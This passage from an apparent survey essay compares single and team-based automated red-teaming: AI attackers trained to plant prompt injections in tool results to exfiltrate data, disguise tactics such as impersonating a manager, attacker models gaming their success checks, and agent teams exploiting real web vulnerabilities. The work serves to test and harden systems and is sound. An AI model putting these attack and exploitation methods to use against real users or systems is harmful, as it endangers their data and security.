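In each round, the training program chooses a task, a defender and a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outsider. It also chooses where the attack goes, usually in the result of one of the defender's tool calls. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender before it submits a final attack. It gets no reward if an automatic check finds that it broke the rules, for instance by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise, the defender continues its task with the attack in place, and both models learn from the outcome.

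Trying out drafts is valuable in itself. OpenAI gave a different attacker model a fixed number of queries to a defender, which it could use either for independent attempts or for successive attempts that each built on what it had learned. The attacker broke the defender in more scenarios when it built on earlier attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. Independent attempts are like many copies of the attacker without a memory, so a single searcher with a memory did better than many copies without one on the same query budget. The experiment did not compare a single searcher with copies that each had a memory of their own, or with specialists.

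In early experiments, OpenAI trained the attacker against only one defender, and it often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. When the defender stayed fixed, the attacker also did worse against models it hadn't trained against. Letting the defender learn helps, but may not be enough to keep the attacks varied. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, updating the defender delayed the narrowing, but attackers with and without an updated defender were in a similar state by the 24th round.

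OpenAI's solution was to use many defenders, especially ones that were highly resistant to different kinds of attack. If one defender ignores messages from someone posing as a manager and another ignores sad stories, the attacker can't rely on either approach and has to find each defender's weakness. AlphaStar's exploiters also specialised by opponent, but they were separate models, whereas GPT-Red specialises within a single model.

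OpenAI trained an early version of its attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Some of them failed, and OpenAI concludes that the attacker had learned varied strategies for different models. But some attacks may have failed only because the other defender was stronger, which could happen even if the attacker knew just one trick. If the attacks found for each of two defenders fail on the other, that is better evidence that the attacker exploited different weaknesses.

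These experiments vary the number of defenders while keeping the number of attackers fixed. They show that one attacker can produce more varied attacks if it trains against varied targets, but OpenAI doesn't compare GPT-Red with a team of attackers given the same total computing power. A smaller developer may not have many strong defenders to train against, so using several attackers could be an easier way for it to get variety.

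GPT-Red's large lead over people is also weaker evidence about variety than it appears. In the scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection contest, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when it had to write a single attack without testing it. When it could try out drafts, it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still. So the 84% success rate came partly from testing drafts and partly from GPT-Red's training.

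The contest fixed the scenarios and the attackers' goals in advance, so nobody could earn credit for thinking of a new kind of failure. OpenAI cautions that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. The company has also trained GPT-Red less on images, multi-turn conversations and requests for forbidden content. Human specialists would probably be most useful in those areas and in ones that nobody has yet thought to include.

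OpenAI has better evidence that one attacker can prepare a defender for other people's attacks. After training partly on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the contest, though the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success. In the Go experiments, by contrast, defenders that beat familiar attackers still lost to new ones. However, the contestants had written their attacks for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

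### Other general-purpose attackers

GPT-Red took an exceptional amount of computing power, but researchers have also trained small models to pursue many goals. Padmakumar and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, began with Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. A larger model turned each goal into specific examples, suggested ways to disguise the request, and wrote a checklist for judging whether an attack had worked. The researchers combined the examples and disguises into 36,220 different sets of instructions for training.

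The best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal it had trained on, up from 34% before training. Its success rate on new kinds of goal rose from 21% to 29%. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 38% on the new goals. Training can therefore improve a general-purpose attacker on unfamiliar kinds of goal, but by much less than on familiar ones.

In early experiments, the team trained some attackers on a single goal, which makes them the closest to specialists in this study. These attackers usually wrote simpler attacks and more often exploited flaws in the automatic check that decided whether they had succeeded. At the shop, a tester might similarly discover that the scoring program counts any message containing the word "refund" as a success. Training on many goals may have prevented this, because a trick that fools one check won't work on all of them.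 But the single-goal attackers were also judged by a fixed detector instead of a language model with a checklist, so the number of goals may not be the cause.

Training on many goals didn't make the successful attacks more varied. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied on average than those of the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks, so success and variety don't always conflict. Padmakumar and colleagues measured variety with embeddings, which can miss differences between strategies.

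*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses one model to generate attacks and relies on rules for variety. The model gets separate instructions for each of six categories of threat, and the system repeatedly rewrites the most promising attacks. The final collection must be varied and include every category. When the researchers removed the variety requirement, the attacks converged on templates, and without the coverage requirement, the search missed whole categories.

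This system found 47 confirmed failures in GPT-OSS-20B. With the same number of queries, human experts found 12, fixed templates found 18 and an earlier automated attacker found 23. Counting queries favours a program over people, who may spend several minutes thinking about each message. The comparison with the other automated methods tests the whole system, not just the separate instructions. Still, the result shows that a developer can organise a search by category without training a separate attacker for each one.

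### Can instructions turn one model into many specialists?

If instructions are enough to produce different specialists, a developer could get much of the benefit of a team from one model. The shop could run the same attacker four times, telling it to focus on a different area each time: refunds, hidden instructions, legal promises and conversations in Polish. A general improvement to that model could help all four searches.

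Wang, Xue and colleagues ran the clearest test of this idea, comparing models before any reinforcement learning. They trained one model on example attacks in the ordinary way and another to follow instructions that name a type of harm and a style. The table compares the coverage of these two models with that of the single GFlowNet attacker.

| Target | One model, no cell named | One model, cell named | GFlowNet attacker |
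|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 75% | 74% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 83% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 82% | 80% |

Naming the cell raised coverage by 9 to 15 percentage points. With that change, a single model matched or slightly exceeded the GFlowNet attacker's coverage without reinforcement learning. The instructed model's attacks were weaker on two of the targets, where its QD-Scores were 64.0 and 66.3, against 80.2 and 77.0 for the GFlowNet attacker. It also had an advantage because its instructions used the same categories as the scoring grid. Still, the result shows that telling one model what to try can produce much of the variety people seek from a team.

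Reinforcement learning can undo this effect. If the attacker earns a reward for any success, it may learn to pose as the manager every time, even when instructed to tell a sad story. Wang, Xue and colleagues avoid this by having judges check the style as well as the harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues also reward their attacker for following the strategy in its instructions. They suggest that training with several sets of instructions might be a simple way to restore variety, but they didn't try it.

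More capable models may need less of this special training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red readily follows a few examples or general guidance about strategy, and that its attacks vary even across repeated attempts at the same task. These observations come from reading the attacks, and OpenAI does not report how many more distinct failures such guidance produces. Feffer and colleagues' experiment with broad and narrow instructions does not answer that question either.

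Instructions can also misdirect an attacker. For some of Padmakumar and colleagues' new goals, neither the trained attackers nor the original model succeeded. The larger model had changed these goals so much when writing the instructions that the attackers were pursuing something different from what the automatic detectors looked for. Someone should therefore read each set of instructions, and test the detector on a known failure, before treating a search that finds no failures as a sign that an area is safe.

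An instruction also can't supply a skill that the model lacks. Telling an attacker to write in Polish won't help much if its Polish is poor. Training a separate attacker or hiring a Polish speaker would work better. Ozcam and colleagues trained separate attackers for English and Turkish, but they didn't compare the pair with one bilingual attacker given the same total training. When one model already has all the skills the search needs, separate instructions are worth trying first because they cost less than training separate attackers.

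## Do combined automated tools find more where failures can be counted?

Counts of a chatbot's failures depend on a judge, a grid or a similarity cutoff. Counts are firmer when the failures are pictures mislabeled by an image classifier, program crashes, or security flaws from a known list. Researchers have compared single tools with combinations of tools in all three settings, though only some of the comparisons gave each side the same amount of computing.

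### Four attacks on an image classifier

An image classifier gives each picture a label, such as "cat" or "lorry". An attacker can often make it give the wrong label by changing the pixels slightly. Researchers therefore report a classifier's robust accuracy, which is the share of test images it still labels correctly under attack. If the attack is weak, this figure will be too high.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and differ in how they measure that error. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth makes random changes and uses only the classifier's output scores. An image counts as broken if any of the four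 attacks succeeds.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a varied set of attacks, on 49 classifiers with published defences. Most papers in the field had relied on a single attack. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 classifiers. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. For the other one, the original evaluators had restarted a single attack 180 times, with 200 steps each, and got a figure 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. Repeating one attack can therefore match a varied set, but in this case it took far more computing.

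The table shows robust accuracy for three of the classifiers.

| Defence | First error measure | Second error measure | Smallest change | Random changes | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2018 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| From 2019 | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 66.9% |
| From 2020 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

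Combining four attacks hardly improved on the best single attack for each classifier. The difference was less than one percentage point for 41 of the 46 classifiers in Croce and Hein's main table, and never more than 2.2 points. Even that may overstate the benefit of variety, because the best single attack wasn't given as much computing time as all four together.

But the best attack varied. Random changes worked best on handwritten digits, and the attack using the second error measure worked best on most photographs. A tester who used only that second attack would have come within about one point of the combined figure on average, but missed it by nearly 14 points for the 2020 defence in the table. Each of the other three attacks did at least 59 points worse than the best one on at least one classifier. AutoAttack's main advantage is that the tester doesn't have to know beforehand which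 attack will work.

A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to how a particular defence works. Croce and Hein had to change their own set, AutoAttack, for defences that add randomness to the classifier. They averaged 20 calculations before each step and dropped the attack that looks for the smallest change, because a little randomness could undo its successes. They recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. The RobustBench leaderboard lists each defence's best known accuracy alongside its accuracy under AutoAttack, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes, so the leaderboard can include results from attacks tailored to one defence. That paper also replaces the hand-picked set with combinations of attacks found by automated search.

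### Fuzzers that share what they find

Fuzzers, which test software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs, allow a fairer comparison because researchers can give every arrangement the same processors for the same amount of time. *EnFuzz* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) ran different fuzzers together and had them share any input that reached new code or caused a crash.

They use a small example to explain how sharing helps. A bug lies behind two checks, each requiring a particular phrase. One fuzzer is good at producing the first phrase and the other at producing the second, so neither reaches the bug alone. If the first fuzzer shares an input that passes the first check, the second fuzzer can build on it to pass the second check. A fraud investigator and a Polish speaker could find the online shop's Polish refund trick in the same way, but only if they talked to each other during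 the search.

Chen and colleagues tested the fuzzers on 24 widely used programs. Each arrangement ran on four processor cores for 24 hours, and they repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the average number of distinct bugs found. AFL and libFuzzer are popular fuzzers that track a program's behaviour in different ways, and Radamsa generates variations on sample files.

| What ran on the four cores | Shared finds? | Distinct bugs |
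|---|---|---|
| Four copies of AFL | Yes | 34 |
| Four copies of libFuzzer, the best single fuzzer | Yes | 37 |
| Two copies of AFL and two modified versions of it | No | 12 |
| The same four | Yes | 37 |
| AFL, two modified versions of it and libFuzzer | Yes | 53 |
| AFL, one modified version of it, libFuzzer and Radamsa | Yes | 60 |

With the same total effort, the most varied mix of fuzzers found 62% more bugs than the best set of copies of a single fuzzer, which is strong evidence for mixing different searchers. Mixing similar fuzzers added little, since AFL and its modified versions found only three more bugs than four copies of AFL. Most of the improvement came when libFuzzer replaced the second copy of AFL. Sharing between fuzzers was just as important, because the same four found 12 bugs without it and 37 with it.

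As with the image classifiers, much of the mix's advantage came from having the right tool for each target. If someone had known which fuzzer would do best on each of the 24 programs and run four copies of it, they would have found 53 bugs in total. That accounts for 16 of the 23 bugs by which the mix beat libFuzzer. The other seven or so came from combining fuzzers on the same program.

The mix's lead might also have been smaller if the copies had coordinated better, even without more variety. One modified version of AFL chooses which inputs to work on using statistics about its search, but its copies don't share those statistics. Partly for this reason, the original AFL did best among the AFL-based fuzzers on 14 of the 24 programs when each fuzzer had four cores, but on only five when each had one.

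In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, which used four small programs with planted bugs, a single specialist did almost as well as a team. A fuzzer called QSYM, which analyses a program's logic to work out which inputs will get past its checks, found 1,170 bugs. A mix of QSYM, AFL and two modified versions of AFL found 1,178. The AFL-based fuzzers that lacked QSYM's analysis each found at most 14. But on the 24 larger programs QSYM found 33 bugs, one fewer than AFL, so a tester who chose it for its success on the small programs would have gained nothing.

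Chen and colleagues counted two crashes as the same bug if they happened at the same place in the code. This rule is firmer than the similarity measures used for chatbot attacks, but it can still merge two bugs or count one twice. They also ran the fuzzers on 15 real programs and libraries, where the mix found 60 previously unknown bugs and no single fuzzer found more than 35. Forty-four of the 60 bugs received CVE numbers.

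### A planner and its specialists

AI agents can look for flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a page that shows one customer another's invoices. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) describes an early team of such agents, built on GPT-4. A planning agent explored a website and decided what to try, and a manager sent in one of six other agents. Most of the six specialised in one type of flaw and had their own instructions and reference documents, while one was a general web hacker.

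The test used 14 real flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. The team exploited 42% of them, or about six, when given five attempts at each. A single GPT-4 agent exploited half as many. The team succeeded on 18% of individual attempts, 4.3 times the single agent's rate.

Zhu and colleagues then removed parts of the team:

| Change to the team | Success within five attempts | Success on one attempt |
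|---|---|---|
| A general agent replaced the specialists | Half as high | 2.1 times lower |
| No reference documents | 20% lower | 2.1 times lower |
| Specialists chosen at random, with no planner | 6 times lower | 13 times lower |

The specialists achieved very little without a manager to decide where to send each one. In one case, the manager used earlier agents' runs to direct another specialist to a site's administration pages, where it found the flaw. The manager could not have done this if each specialist had been confined to a fixed area. Giving the next hour to whoever is likely to add most also requires reviewing the search while it is under way.

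There were only 14 flaws, however, so halving the team's success means finding about three fewer. The comparison with the single agent also gives the team an advantage, because one team attempt could contain many searches. In one attempt that Zhu and colleagues describe, three specialists each had three tries. Team attempts cost $4.39 each on average, and the paper doesn't show what a single agent would have found for the same money.

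### Copies, roles and human professionals

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared five ways of organising agents on 20 small targets, each with one planted flaw, and tested each arrangement with three models. The costs per run below are calculated from the paper's figures for cost per confirmed flaw.

| Arrangement | Runs that confirmed the flaw | Cost per run |
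|---|---|---|
| One agent, which tests its guesses in order | 50.8% | 3 cents |
| Three independent copies, keeping the best result | 64.2% | 9 cents |
| Three copies that vote on what to test | 45.8% | 10 cents |
| A planner that sends its first guess to another agent | 36.7% | 4 cents |
| A planner with a second branch that tests an alternative | 51.7% | 8 cents |

The three copies did best but cost three times as much as one agent. If every run had an independent 50.8% chance of success, at least one of three would have succeeded 88% of the time. The actual figure was much lower because some targets were too hard for nearly every agent. The copies beat the single agent by 20 points when the agents couldn't see the source code and by 7 points when they could, though the 7-point lead could be due to chance.

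None of these teams divided the search among specialists in different types of flaw, so the experiment tests the number of agents and how they work together, not specialisation. It also doesn't show what one agent could have done with three times the money.

Dividing a job into steps worked better in *Symbolic Execution Meets Multi-LLM Orchestration* (2026), where four agents with separate roles looked for memory errors in incomplete pieces of code. The team detected 26 of 31 known flaws, while a single agent detected 16. The team took 6.8 minutes per file and the single agent took 4.2. But if the single agent had spent the extra time on independent new attempts, it would still have detected only about 69% of the flaws, compared with the team's 84%. One reason is that the code written for each test compiled 90% of the time for the team and 58% for the single agent. The separate roles made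 each test more likely to run, which is a different benefit from searching more widely.

The best evidence on breadth comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), in which ten professionals looked for security flaws in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Each actively worked for up to ten hours. Together they found 49 distinct flaws, and no individual found more than 13.

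Their findings overlapped little. The published figures imply about 69 valid reports. Eight people found the same flaw and six found another, which leaves about 55 reports for the remaining 47 flaws. At least 39 flaws must therefore have been found by only one person each. The Good-Turing formula gives the next valid report from a similar tester a better than even chance of describing a new flaw. On a target this large, ten people are very useful, though they worked ten times as many hours as one person. Lin and colleagues didn't test what one professional could find in 100 hours.

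They also built a team of AI agents called ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor writes instructions for other agents and a checker screens their reports. Using only GPT-5, ARTEMIS found six valid flaws in ten hours. Two single-agent programs using the same model found four each, but one stopped in under 20 minutes and the other in just under two hours. A second version of ARTEMIS used several models as supervisors, one of which, Claude Sonnet 4, also did the searching. It found nine flaws, but its models differed from the first version's in strength as well as variety. Eight of the ten people found fewer than nine.

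At the hourly rates Lin and colleagues give, ten hours of ARTEMIS cost about $30 per valid flaw with the GPT-5 version and about $66 with the mixed version, compared with about $87 for ten hours of an average participant's work. These figures leave out the time someone must spend rejecting false reports, which made up five of the GPT-5 version's 11 submissions.

People and agents also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required clicking through a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS missed it. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that no participant did, because people's browsers wouldn't open its pages and the agents worked from a command line. When Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It evidently had the skill but needed direction on where to look, which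 a well-chosen assignment might provide.

### Do different models miss different flaws?

Programs may differ little from one another even if they differ greatly from people. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 265 real code changes, each of which had introduced a security flaw. A model got credit only if a judge model decided that it had correctly explained the cause of the flaw. The judge was one of the eight models being tested, but a second judge agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts.

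| Who reviewed the changes | Flaws found, out of 265 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 |
| Grok 4.6, the best single model | 207 |
| The best four models together | 241 |
| All eight together | 242 |

The next three models added 34 flaws to the best model's total, and the other four added one more. If the models had missed flaws independently, the top four would together have missed about one of the 265. They missed 24, because the flaws that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the rest.

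Using a newer model helped more than keeping an older one on the team. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor missed, and the predecessor found only four that GPT-6 sol missed. Each model ran once, and the runs weren't matched for cost. By Yang and colleagues' estimates, a developer could run GPT-6 sol five times for less than the $3.20 that Grok cost per change. The paper doesn't report how many flaws five runs would find.

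Sending the models to different parts of the code would have prevented few of their misses. In 68% of misses, the model reported something in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. Avoiding those misses would have required more skill at analyzing the code.

Specialised instructions and tools had mixed effects. Claude Opus 5.5 found 7.7 percentage points more of the flaws when it ran inside a security-review system from its developer, Anthropic, including six that all eight models had missed in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 sol found 8.3 points fewer with a security tool from OpenAI, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's system cost about ten times as much as ordinary use, and OpenAI's cost about five times as much.

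Evidence from another set of bugs also suggests that models resemble one another more than they resemble people. *PROBE* (2026) ran the same agent nine times. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that all nine runs missed and an 87% chance of finding one that all nine found. Across 28 types of bug, the agent's runs typically rediscovered one another's finds at 6.3 times the rate at which they found bugs from a human reference set. A human tester might therefore add more variety to a group of models than another model would, although people may also notice a different kind of bug, such as those that users complain about.

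Adding a conventional tool to an agent doesn't always help either. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reviewed 20 applications with and without a required scan by software from the security company Snyk. At the same effort setting, one arrangement found 80 of 108 known flaws and the other found 81. Only five flaws were found by one and missed by the other. Each arrangement ran only once, though, and in *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) no arrangement of agents found all the known flaws in one run.

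### What coordination costs

Agents that work together use part of their budget to read, write and check one another's messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that this overhead ranged from 58% to 515% across four team designs, although all four had the same total number of reasoning tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes). The number of turns the agents took also rose as a power of the number of agents.

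In that study, errors that spread from one agent to another did more harm than overhead, which alone did not clearly predict poor results. These errors were particularly harmful on tasks that a single agent already handled well. David and Gervais's central planner, for example, passed on only its first guess, which later agents could confirm or reject but not replace. The single agent could go on to its second guess, and it succeeded more often.

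Agents may also use extra tokens by each reading the same material. David and Gervais built two larger targets, one with about 113,000 tokens of source code. Three copies of an agent that each read all of it would use about 339,000 tokens before testing anything. Dividing the code among them would save most of those tokens, but an agent might then miss a flaw that depends on code in another agent's part.

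Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason why passing messages can hurt. Let C be everything a single agent has read and worked out, M the messages that a team would make from it, and Y the correct answer. Then:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

Here I(Y; C) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. A summary can lose relevant information but can't create it, so an agent that makes perfect use of C should do at least as well as one that sees only M.

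Tran and Kiela gave one agent and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent answered 39% of questions correctly on average, and the teams answered between 31% and 38%. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every token limit except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

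This result applies only partly to a search for failures. The formula assumes that the single agent already has all the information, but agents testing different parts of a website collect different information. A team answering a question must also reconcile its members' work into one answer, while a red team can add together the failures its members find. Independent searchers therefore avoid most of the loss that Tran and Kiela describe, but a team led by a planner does not.

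By their argument, teams should also catch up when a single agent has too much material to use well. Lin and colleagues' results fit this. On single-machine puzzles, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% and a single agent with the same model solved 45.9%, a difference they attribute to chance. ARTEMIS outperformed the single agents on the network of 8,000 machines, where it worked in sessions, summarising its progress and clearing its memory between them. The single agents stopped early, so some of ARTEMIS's lead may come from its ability to keep working rather than from having several agents. A single agent that took notes and restarted itself in the same way might have done as well.
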